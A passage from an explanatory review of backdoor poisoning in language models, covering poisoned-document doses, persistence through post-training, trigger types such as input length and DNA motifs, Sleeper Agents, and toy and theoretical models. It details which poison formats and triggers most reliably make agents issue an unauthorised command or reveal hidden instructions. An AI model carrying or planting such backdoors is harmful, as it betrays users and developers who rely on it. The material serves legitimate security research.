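| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
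| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Scores rose after supervised fine-tuning because it taught the models to issue commands, not because clean data strengthened the backdoor. A raw pretrained model has no chat format and scores close to zero on command-line tasks of any kind, so it can hardly produce the planted command even if it has learned the rule. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, one scored 1.3% before fine-tuning and another 85.0%. Afterwards, all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7%. A developer who tested the 1.3% model straight after pretraining would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

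The same fact limits what the study shows about persistence. Measuring how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning requires knowing its strength before and after, and the study has no usable figure for its strength before. The behaviour was still present at the end, at the rates in the table, but fine-tuning may have removed much of it.

Preference optimisation changed almost nothing, which is unsurprising after about 220 updates at a very low learning rate. Reinforcement learning lowered the average for the rare string by a quarter to a half at each size, but left the strongest ordinary-text backdoor unchanged. None of the three stages trained directly against the planted behaviour, whereas Souly and colleagues' "simulated alignment" did, and it brought their German switch in Pythia close to zero.

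Their Llama experiment is harder to reconcile, because 100,000 unrelated harmless examples removed the backdoor, whereas the agents kept theirs through more clean fine-tuning than that. A difference in the backdoors' initial strength may be enough to explain this, since Llama was trained on at most 1,000 poisoned conversations and the agents on about half a million poisoned documents. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links a backdoor's survival to its initial strength, among other factors. It also found that clean supervised fine-tuning substantially cut the attack success rate of software-engineering agents, while later reinforcement learning could preserve or even raise the remaining rate.

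### Smaller doses

The researchers also trained models on less poison, with one run for each combination. Some runs used the full 100 billion tokens, and others used a corpus scaled to model size. All the rates below were measured after post-training.

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one hit in 32 | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
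| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0% | 0% |
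| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0% | 0% |

Five more runs used 250 documents, two with the rare string and three with the ordinary text, and none of the resulting models issued the command.

The first three rows give a dose-response curve for one model size, at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0005%. The drop after the first row looks steeper than it probably is, because that row shows the highest-scoring of three runs at that rate, and the lowest scored only 3.8%.

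At 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared at least once for 14 of the 1,000 triggered prompts (1.4%). It appeared about 22 times in 32,000 attempts, or about 7 times in 10,000. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. If the trigger had no effect, the chance that all 14 affected prompts would be triggered ones is about 1 in 16,000, so this dose had a small but real effect.

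The smaller dose worked better than the larger one, presumably because of chance differences between the two runs, as the researchers assume. Chance in the test prompts doesn't explain it, because the order was the same in a second test that put the trigger at a random position in the same tasks, with 1.7% at 2,500 documents and 0.4% at 50,000.

The result for the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the fourth row is even stranger. It was trained on a tenth of the full dose but reached 20.8%, more than twice the best result among the three models of its size that received the full dose. Its poison rate was also lower, at 0.025%, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains the result. The smaller corpus, 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, may have helped, but it is more likely that results vary more between seeds than the three runs suggest. If so,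 the rare-string results, which rise with model size (2.1%, 4.0%, 10.5%), could easily fall in a different order in a repeat, and the evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from the ordinary-text trigger.

When the corpus grew with the model, the same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three sizes. These runs are closest in design to Souly and colleagues' main series, in which model size and the amount of clean text also rose together. The results are uneven and come from a single run at each size, so they don't show whether the effects of model size and clean text cancel out.

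The most effective combination was the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger. The researchers tested it with 250 poisoned documents, after which it never issued the command, and with about 500,000, after which it issued the command on 92.7% of prompts. They tested no doses in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that two-thousandfold range.

### Half a million tokens, two very different results

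The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that sufficed for gibberish. The two experiments have little else in common.

| | Gibberish | Unauthorised command |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250, about 1,680 tokens each | 2,500, about 200 tokens each |
| What the poison contained | The trigger followed by the behaviour | The rule, stated in prose |
| What the model had to produce | Any incoherent text | One exact command |
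| Type of prompt | An excerpt to continue | A request to an agent |
| Time of the test | After pretraining | After three stages of post-training |
| Score | Average rise in perplexity | Share of prompts with a hit in 32 attempts |
| Runs at this dose | Three for each model and corpus | One |
| Outcome | Success in every run | 1.4% |

The table also shows why the five failures with 250 documents don't contradict the 250-document result. The documents in the failed attempts were short, totalling about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the gibberish dose.

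Post-training is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference in outcome. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the gibberish behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' models was still strong after post-training. At the same rate, and with the same number of poisoned tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued its command on only 0.8% of prompts. Both the agent and Zhang and colleagues' models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, although the models and the details of post-training differed.

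The more likely reason is that issuing the command is much harder than producing gibberish. The model has to remember a particular string, connect it with the trigger and use it correctly in the middle of a task. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The comparison suggests that they need many times more, though a controlled test would have to teach both behaviours to the same models.

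### Stating the rule and showing it in use

The results so far come from poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose. The researchers also tried poison that demonstrated the behaviour, at the same 0.1% rate. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models reached 92.7% after post-training when the poison stated the rule and 3.2% when it demonstrated the behaviour. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

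Their explanation is that clean conversations can overwrite the pattern of response a demonstration teaches, but never contradict a statement, which the model learns more like a fact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. In models trained on an artificial grammar, fine-tuning quickly suppressed an old behaviour but took much longer to degrade the internal features behind it.

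It is also possible that models trained on the demonstrations never learned a behaviour that carried over to the test. They scored at most 0.3% on average straight after pretraining, but scores at that stage are too unreliable to distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. Either way, two poisons with the same trigger, target behaviour and number of tokens differed almost thirtyfold in effect, which token or document counts would not have predicted.

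### Do larger models keep a backdoor better?

Before the experiments on poisoned pretraining, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to show one of two conditional behaviours, writing vulnerable code or repeating a hostile phrase, and then gave them ordinary safety training. As Souly and colleagues summarise the results, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective safety method against them, especially in smaller models.

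That work established that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it didn't measure dose. The behaviours came from fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation and doubt that a real attacker would have such access. Their own pretraining backdoor for harmful compliance did not survive safety training, but one in the agentic study did, at least at a high dose.

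Other evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor survives better in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor installed by plain fine-tuning kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on company preferences, the larger models also lost more of the effect during clean fine-tuning.

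Studies of how model size affects the forgetting of ordinary abilities also have conflicting results. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models forgot less when fine-tuned on new language pairs. *CapTrack* (2026), which covers a wider range of abilities, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, and attributed forgetting mainly to the training objective, the data and the ability being tested.

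The agentic study can't settle this, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains after post-training, not how much was lost. Its researchers expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating a trend across three sizes to models hundreds of times larger, and they assume that the poison makes up the same share of the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that share would be about 50 million documents of the length used here.

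## How the choice of trigger changes the count

Most of the experiments so far used only one or two triggers each, so they show little about how much the trigger matters. A trigger is a rule the model learns from examples, and some rules take more examples than others. Three studies from 2026 use more unusual rules: several strings that must all be present, sequences that end in a common token, and the length of the input.

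### Triggers made of several strings

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, varied the trigger while keeping the behaviour and the training method the same. Kaneko fine-tuned all the weights of four open assistants, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to reply to the trigger with one fixed phrase. In one experiment, the model had to give the phrase only when the prompt contained all of k strings, with k running from 1 to 10. The contrast examples included prompts with only some of the strings.

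For each k, Kaneko tried 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, with five seeds, and recorded the smallest number at which the error on new prompts fell to 5%. With r for the ASR and r_c for the false-trigger rate,

error = [(1 − r) + r_c] / 2.

To pass, a model needs an attack success rate at least 90 percentage points above its false-trigger rate. A model that gives the phrase to everyone fails, with an error of 50%.

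The number of examples needed grew with k. The experiment measured that growth only coarsely, because each sample size was roughly three times the previous one. The number needed seems to include the contrast examples, so the count of poisoned examples alone would be lower.

Kaneko also trained models to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, which gives a rough upper limit on the number needed to install it. Recognition took as many examples as installing the backdoor, or one step more. When the labels came from the poisoned model's own replies instead of the true rule, recognition took about one further step for three to eight strings. It failed in some runs at nine strings and in most runs at ten, but these were failures to recover the trigger, not to install it. At eight strings, recognition from the model's replies still needed no more than 10,000 examples, so installing that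 trigger probably took no more than about 3,000, which is one step fewer.

Some growth is to be expected, because the model needs evidence that every string matters. Suppose that each contrast example lacks exactly one of the k strings, chosen at random. The average number of contrast examples needed before every string has been missing at least once is

k × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k),

which is 1 for one string, 3 for two, 11 for five and 29 for ten. This is only a minimum, since a model rarely learns from a single counterexample.

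The pass mark may also become easier to meet as k grows. If every untriggered test prompt lacks exactly one string, a model that ignores one of the strings has a false-trigger rate of 50% when k is two, which clearly fails, but only 10% when k is ten, which just passes if its ASR is perfect. The growth in Kaneko's results could therefore understate how many more examples it takes to learn a ten-string rule exactly.

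### A trigger that 10,000 examples could not install

Another of Kaneko's experiments used lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was present if the number at a particular position was 512 or more. In the other, each number had a secret weight, and the trigger was present if the weighted sum of all 16 left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024. In both versions, half of all possible lists contain the trigger.

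Each score in the table averages the attack success rate (ASR) with the share of untriggered lists on which the model behaved normally. A model that ignores the trigger scores 50%. Each range covers the four models.

| Triggered examples | One position | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 52% | 49% to 51% |
| 100 | 53% to 62% | 48% to 51% |
| 1,000 | 68% to 83% | 49% to 52% |
| 10,000 | 86% to 94% | 50% to 51% |

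With 10,000 triggered examples, the one-position rule gave an ASR of 81% to 92% and a false-trigger rate of 4% to 9%. For the weighted sum, both rates ranged from 8% to 30% and rose and fell together, so the models produced the phrase more or less at random. They had memorised much of their training data, scoring 82% to 87% on the training lists, but had not learned the rule.

Kaneko's theoretical argument explains why more poison might not help. Fine-tuning on poisoned data teaches the model the trigger from labelled examples, so it can't install a rule that the model can't learn from them. For some triggers, then, there may be no practical number of examples that is enough. An attacker is unlikely to choose a weighted sum, but the comparison rules out a single number for all triggers, because the models, the behaviour and the training method were the same in both columns.

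The exact figures depend on the training mixture. The training data had about nine ordinary conversations for every triggered or untriggered list, so runs with larger doses also had more clean data and more gradient steps. The rise in the middle column may be partly due to longer training.

More natural triggers fell between these extremes. At 10,000 triggered examples, a particular sentence structure gave an ASR of 84% and a false-trigger rate of 12%; a writing style gave 76% and 18%; and a statistical pattern in word choice gave 89% and 9%. None of these averages would meet the 5% error standard from the experiment with several strings.

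### Competition from clean data in DNA models

A trigger can also be hard to install because the model keeps learning something else about it from clean data. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, measured this effect in models trained on DNA, which is written in four letters. The planted behaviour was to follow the trigger with one fixed, meaningless sequence.

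The main model for this question, GENERator, had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, each a block of six letters. The researchers tested three triggers, each in a separate model: a common promoter motif called the TATA box, the binding site of a protein called CTCF, and an invented sequence absent from the corpus. They removed natural occurrences of each full trigger from the clean data but could not remove the individual tokens. The last token of the TATA trigger was the third most frequent in the corpus, with about 31 million occurrences.

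They define the exposure ratio as

ρ = N_adv / N_nat,

where N_adv is the number of poisoned exposures to the trigger and its planted continuation, and N_nat is the number of times the trigger's last token occurs in the corpus.

| Trigger | Length in tokens | Exposure ratio ρ | Poisoned share of training at 80% activation | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 0.00087, or 1 in 1,150 | Never reached, up to 2% | Failed |
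| CTCF site | 3 | 0.00446, or 1 in 224 | About 0.55% | Above 95% |
| Invented sequence | 4 | 0.00394, or 1 in 254 | About 0.80% | Above 95% |

Poisoning 1% of a full training run means poisoning about 13,000 stretches of DNA. The TATA trigger still did not work after about 27,000, while the other two triggers worked with fewer.

According to Koilakos and colleagues, the model was predicting mostly from the last token. If so, the poison had to teach it what follows that token in general, and millions of clean examples taught it otherwise. A short calculation supports this for the TATA box. A model that looked only at the last token would give the planted continuation a probability of roughly

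natural probability + ρ = 0.0016 + 0.0009 = 0.0025.

The poisoned model's median was 0.0021, compared with 0.0014 for a clean model.

The same calculation fails for the triggers that worked. It predicts probabilities of about 0.005 for the CTCF site and 0.004 for the invented sequence, but the poisoned models' medians were 0.999 and 0.998. A ratio of 1 in 224 is too low to explain those medians by itself. The models must have used the earlier tokens to recognise the whole trigger, which never had a different continuation in the clean data.

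It is less clear why the model did not do the same for the TATA box. The researchers replaced one token at a time in a clean model's prompt and measured how much its predictions changed. Replacing the last TATA token changed them 2.8 times as much as replacing the first. But replacing the first token of the CTCF site had about as small an effect, and the CTCF trigger worked. The test also used a clean model, so it doesn't show which tokens a poisoned model could learn to use.

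Trigger length is another possible explanation, because the trigger that failed was also the shortest. One passage in the paper describes the CTCF site's last token as three orders of magnitude rarer than the failed trigger's, but that gap is in frequency rank. The exposure ratios imply that the failed trigger's last token occurred only about 5 to 12 times as often, depending on the dose used to calculate them.

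Results from a second DNA model show that the last-token ratio can't be a general threshold. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 that treats each letter as a token, so any trigger ends in one of four tokens, each of which occurs about 6 billion times in the training data. With fewer than 29,000 poisoned exposures, the ratio is at most about 1 in 200,000, far lower than for the trigger that failed in GENERator. Yet all three triggers worked in Evo 2, including a slightly longer version of the TATA box, and reached roughly 80% activation at similar doses, between 0.6% and 0.7% of training.

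A single letter is such a weak predictor of what comes next that this model has to use a longer context. The poisoned examples probably compete with clean text that matches whatever context the model uses, which may be one token or the whole trigger. This would explain the results for both DNA models, but it remains a conjecture because each trigger had only one training run and the two models differ in size, corpus and tokens.

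Each minimum dose came from a checkpoint within a single run, and the researchers added poison faster towards the end, when less clean training remained to weaken it. They therefore describe these doses as lower bounds on what an attacker would need. Checkpoints with more poison had also had more training, so the curves don't separate the effects of the two.

### Input length as a trigger

A trigger can be a property of the input other than its wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to change their behaviour according to the length of the input, which language models can detect because they encode the position of each token.

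The basic task was to sort news items into four topics. If an item reached a certain length, the model was meant to choose one fixed topic regardless of the item's subject. The main experiments used four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma-3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Olmo-3 families. The usual training set had 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned examples, and the researchers updated all the weights over three passes.

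With 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 91.4% ± 8.5 points. It approached 100% at a poison rate of about 5%, or roughly 150 examples. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed stable at every poison rate, but the paper gives no false-trigger rate for 90 examples. When a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on the full set of poisoned examples, it assigned the target topic to 24.2% of inputs well below the length threshold. This is about the rate expected for one of four topics, so the poison added essentially no false triggers at those lengths.

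A clean model already assigns the target topic to 25% of long inputs, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.4% is a rise of 66 points out of a possible 75. By that measure, the 90 poisoned examples changed about 89% of the answers that could change.

Long news items may differ from short ones in content as well as length, so Wen and colleagues checked what the model was responding to. They left the text of short inputs unchanged but multiplied the position numbers the model receives, as if the tokens were further apart. Doubling the spacing raised the rate of the target topic from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, so the model had learned to respond to the distances between tokens.

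The model had learned only an approximate length cutoff. In a separate task, where it was trained to reveal the developer's hidden instructions at a threshold of 64 tokens, it did so on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, 55% with 63 and 75% with 65. It reached 100% only at 67. A false-trigger rate measured on much shorter inputs would miss all the activations just below the threshold. Adding more clean examples near a length boundary reduced activations there, but also lowered the highest attack success rate (ASR).

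When the trigger combined length with a rare string, the model began to respond to the string in short inputs, even though the training set had 300 examples with both cues, 300 with only the string, and 300 with only the length, alongside the 3,000 clean ones. The model required both cues only after training on more contrast examples near the length boundary. Kaneko's compound triggers used only strings, so the sample sizes used for them may be too low for rules that combine an obvious cue with a faint one.

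Wen and colleagues also tested competition directly, by adding clean examples that met the length condition but had the correct topic. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three forms of the trigger.

| Conflicting examples | Exact length | Range of lengths | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 86.7% | 94.9% |

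If this test used the standard 300 poisoned examples, one conflicting example for every three poisoned ones was enough to weaken the exact-length trigger. In GENERator, two triggers still worked despite more than 200 natural occurrences of their last token for every poisoned exposure. The results differ because the conflicting news items contained the whole trigger, while the natural DNA contained only its last token. Counting clean examples that share only part of a trigger can therefore greatly overstate how much they compete with the poisoned ones.

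The exact-length figures are uncertain. The first and last match 31/32 and 25/32 after rounding, so the test may have had as few as 32 inputs, which would make the standard error at 78% about 7 points.

### What the counts from different triggers can't show

The 90 examples for input length are fewer than the numbers elsewhere, which might suggest that length is an easy trigger to learn.

| Trigger | Behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples | ASR | False-trigger rate |
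|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | Choose one topic label | All weights, three passes | 90 | 91% | Not given at this dose |
| CTCF site in DNA | Write 520 specified letters | Adapter, one pass | 1,720 | 76% | 0% |
| Number at one position | Reply with a fixed phrase | All weights | 10,000 | 81% to 92% | 4% to 9% |

The second row comes from an experiment by Koilakos and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 50,000 training examples. With 860 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 11.8%. A continuation counted as a success only if all 520 letters were right, so a model that got each letter right with an independent probability of 99.9% would pass 59% of the time. The news classifier only had to choose one of four labels, and it was trained on each example three times. Differences in behaviour, scoring, repetition and the kind of model could each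 explain part of the nineteenfold gap between 90 and 1,720 poisoned examples.

Comparing input length with the year trigger in the Armada experiment has the same problem. In that experiment, the year triggered an extra tool call, and no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Both triggers are less distinctive than a rare string, but producing a topic label is much simpler than making a tool call, and the Armada researchers trained an adapter.

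A rare trigger does not always work better than a common kind of text. In the agentic pretraining experiment, the ordinary-text trigger worked far more often than the rare string. This is the opposite of what competition from clean data would suggest, though the two triggers were also tested with different prompts.

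## Why the number barely grows with the corpus, and when it should

Training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make a model unlearn what the trigger does. This may be the main reason why the number of poisoned examples needed barely grows with the corpus. If so, the number should grow when clean text does contain the trigger. A toy model with two parameters shows how both could happen, and several mathematical theories of backdoors also depend on whether clean text contains the trigger.

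### A toy model with two numbers

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. It makes one yes-or-no decision, whether to show the behaviour. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and log-odds of −8 mean about 0.03%. The model is

log-odds of the behaviour = b + w × t,

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The number b is the general tendency to show the behaviour, and w is the extra push from the trigger. Training starts with b at −8 and w at 0, so the behaviour is very rare on all prompts.

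Each training example produces one gradient step, with a step size of 0.01. If p is the current probability of the behaviour with the trigger and q the probability without it, then:

- a poisoned example raises both b and w by 0.01 × (1 − p);
- a clean example, which lacks the trigger, lowers b by 0.01 × q and leaves w unchanged.

With no clean data, the triggered log-odds z = b + w rise by 0.02 × (1 − p) per poisoned step. Treating the steps as continuous and adding them up from z = −8 gives

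poisoned steps = 50 × (z + eᶻ + 8).

A triggered rate of 50% means z = 0, which takes 50 × 9 = 450 steps. If clean data keep b at −8, only w can rise, so z rises half as fast and reaching 50% takes 900 steps.

| Triggered rate | Steps, no clean data | False-trigger rate | Steps, b held at −8 | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 296 | 0.6% | 591 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 450 | 1.8% | 900 | 0.03% |
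| 90% | 960 | 5.2% | 1,920 | 0.03% |
| 99% | 5,580 | 15.4% | 11,160 | 0.03% |

Halving the step size would double all the numbers, but the ratio between the columns doesn't depend on the step size. Clean data that hold b in place double the number of poisoned steps needed and stop the behaviour from spreading to ordinary prompts.

### What a larger clean corpus changes

Suppose that N poisoned and B clean examples are evenly mixed. The poisoned ones push b up and the clean ones push it down, and b settles roughly where the two cancel:

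N(1 − p) = Bq, so q = (N/B) × (1 − p).

The false-trigger rate therefore settles near the ratio of poisoned to clean examples multiplied by the miss rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that fail to produce the behaviour. With 100 clean examples for each poisoned one and a miss rate of 10%, the false-trigger rate would be about 0.1%.

The false-trigger rate can take a while to settle. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, it climbs to about 5% after roughly 1,900 poisoned steps and then slowly falls.

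The same balance determines how far w has to rise. Early in training p is near zero, so q settles near N/B and b near −ln(B/N). About 3,000 clean examples per poisoned one keep b close to −8. More clean text pushes b lower, but each further reduction takes exponentially more text, because a clean example hardly changes a prediction that is already almost right. Solving the two equations together, when there are at least a few thousand clean examples per poisoned one, gives roughly

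poisoned steps for a 50% triggered rate = 100 × [ln(B/N) + 1.7].

| Clean examples per poisoned one | Poisoned steps for 50% |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 970 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 1,430 |
| 3 million | 1,660 |

The first row is slightly above 900 because b drifts a little below −8 as the triggered rate rises. Each further tenfold increase in clean data per poisoned example adds 230 steps, so a thousandfold increase requires only 1.7 times as much poison.

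In the 250-document experiment, the largest model's standard corpus was 21.7 times the size of the smallest's. In the toy model, the same growth from the first row raises the number of poisoned steps by 29%, from 970 to about 1,250. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, the number would rise to 21,000. The toy model's number grows as the corpus size raised to a power of about 0.08. The 72 pretraining runs are consistent with any exponent up to 0.30, so an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily have missed growth this slow.

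The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their other experiments are even flatter, and the one for resumed pretraining doesn't include dataset size. But the fitting method is too sensitive to rule out slow logarithmic growth.

In the toy model, the number of poisoned examples mostly controls whether the behaviour is installed, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples controls how selective it is. The two thresholds in the 161 fine-tuning runs broadly follow this pattern. Many of those runs also leaked far more than expected from the first table, but the balance equation can account for this. While w is near zero, p equals q, and the equation reduces to N/(N + B), the rate already given for a model that ignores the year.

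### What the toy model leaves out

The most important omission is forgetting. Clean examples without the trigger never change w, so they can't weaken the link between trigger and behaviour. Suppose poisoning leaves b at −8 and w at 10, giving a triggered rate of 88%. A further 100,000 clean examples would lower it only to 85%. In Souly and colleagues' experiment with Llama, the same number of harmless examples brought the attack success rate close to zero.

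Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on unrelated text can disturb a learned association. If each clean step erased a tiny fixed fraction of w, the model would lose as much as it gained once the poisoned examples were far enough apart. Past that point, the attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to produce gibberish from documents about a billion tokens apart, so forgetting over that distance can't have been severe. But 250 documents in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 40 billion tokens apart, and none of the experiments tested a spacing close to that.

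The toy model also treats every example as a separate step of the same kind. It can't reproduce the finding that poisoned examples are less effective when many share a batch. It also overstates the effect of the learning rate. It predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed falls in proportion as the learning rate rises, which did not happen when GPT-3.5-turbo was trained to switch languages.

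Finally, clean data can never help install the behaviour in the toy model. This agrees with the earlier studies of related effects that *Homeopathic Learning* reviews, in which less clean data never weakened the poison, but it conflicts with the paper's own finding that dilution can make a backdoor appear. The toy model tests the behaviour on the same kind of prompt that the poison used, so no separate task can compete with the trigger as the cue.

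### When the count should grow with the corpus

Now suppose that a share f of the clean examples contains the trigger, followed by ordinary behaviour. Each of these lowers both b and w by 0.01 × p. The value of w stops rising when the pushes in each direction cancel:

N(1 − p) = fBp, so p = N/(N + fB).

For a triggered rate of 50%, the attacker needs as many poisoned examples as there are natural occurrences of the trigger. If the trigger's natural frequency f stays the same as the corpus grows, the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

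Suppose that one clean document in a million contains the trigger. A corpus of 10 million documents then has 10 natural occurrences, which hardly matter next to the thousand or so poisoned steps that the toy model needs anyway. A corpus of a billion documents has about a thousand, and competition from them becomes as important as learning the link. A corpus of 100 billion has about 100,000, and the attacker would need at least that many poisoned documents. An experiment on small corpora could therefore find that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for a trigger that would require a constant percentage in larger corpora.

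The occurrences that matter are those the model can't distinguish from a triggered prompt. In the DNA experiments, natural occurrences of a trigger's last token did not stop two of the triggers from working, probably because the model also used the earlier tokens. Souly and colleagues used strings that almost never occur in ordinary text, and for such triggers the toy model predicts a nearly constant count. Their results are weaker evidence about triggers such as a common phrase or a topic.

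The poison rate should also matter for general damage to the model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports pretraining runs in which a share ε of the tokens was poisoned at random. The researchers measured how much this raised perplexity on clean text relative to a matched clean model. The rise was roughly

relative increase in perplexity = C × εᵃ,

with values of C and a that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

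They also prove that the exponent a should usually be exactly 2 if the loss is a smooth function of the weights and of ε. A small share of poison moves the best weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so this shift raises that loss by an amount roughly proportional to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the clean data.

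The proof assumes that the bowl curves upwards in every direction, so that any change in the weights makes predictions on clean text worse. A weight that matters only when a trigger absent from clean text is present, such as w in the toy model, breaks this assumption because changing it doesn't affect those predictions. A fixed number of poisoned examples can therefore install a backdoor in corpora of very different sizes, even though general damage from random poison depends on the poison's share of the corpus.

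### A proof for triggers that clean data never use

A theorem from before the large language-model experiments comes closest to proving a constant count. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, considered a classifier with two labels and a trigger that uses input features absent from all clean data. They proved that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of poisoned examples is at least some constant times

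[V + ln(1/δ)] / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. V is the VC dimension, a measure of the flexibility of a class of models. It is the largest number of points for which the class can fit every possible assignment of labels.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. If the clean set grows without limit, the poisoned share can shrink towards zero and the attack still works, because the classifier in effect learns two separate problems. Clean examples determine its answers on ordinary inputs, but only poisoned examples provide evidence about inputs with the trigger. Learning how to answer triggered inputs therefore takes as many poisoned examples as any learning problem of that kind would need, however many clean examples there are.

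The theorem makes two strong assumptions: the clean data leaves the trigger's features completely unused, and the learner finds a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training set. A language model trained for one pass over its corpus doesn't come close to meeting the second.

The formula's number is also of little use for large networks. For a linear classifier with 1,000 input features, V is 1,001, so the formula gives about 10,000 poisoned examples for a 10% failure rate, before multiplying by the unknown constant. V usually rises with the number of parameters, so for a network with billions of them the guarantee would require a vast number of poisoned examples. Fewer might also work, so the theorem doesn't predict that larger models are harder to poison. It supports the constant count in principle but doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough.

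### Feature learning and the strength of the trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how strong a trigger has to be when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, and proposes this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed.

Their clean data form two clouds of points, one for each label, with random scatter around each centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a chosen direction and changes their label. The direction is the trigger, and α is its strength. The model computes

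output = a·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of the output is the predicted label. Here x is the input, a·x is an ordinary linear score, and u is a direction whose squared term can act as a trigger detector.

In the first version, β is zero and the model is linear. The poison tilts the linear score towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input is also displaced by α, so the effect on its output is proportional to πα². To keep the same attack success rate as π shrinks, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, so α must grow as π^(−1/2).

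The second version allows feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the training data instead of only reweighting fixed ones. The direction u lines up with the trigger, and the poison gives the squared term a weight proportional to πα². On a triggered input, that term is proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. As π shrinks, the required strength α therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

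| | Linear model | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that must stay constant | πα² | πα⁴ |
| Required trigger strength | π^(−1/2) | π^(−1/4) |
| Increase for a fraction 22 times smaller | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |

The last row uses about the same change in poisoned share as between the smallest and largest standard corpora in the 250-document experiment.

Seddik and Seddik tested the prediction on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets, and found slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4 in all four cases. On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and a strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. For the image datasets, the training points in this test came from Gaussian clouds matched to the images, so the test is more a check on the mathematics than on real data. In a separate comparison of neural networks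 with frozen and trainable features, feature learning reduced the strength needed.

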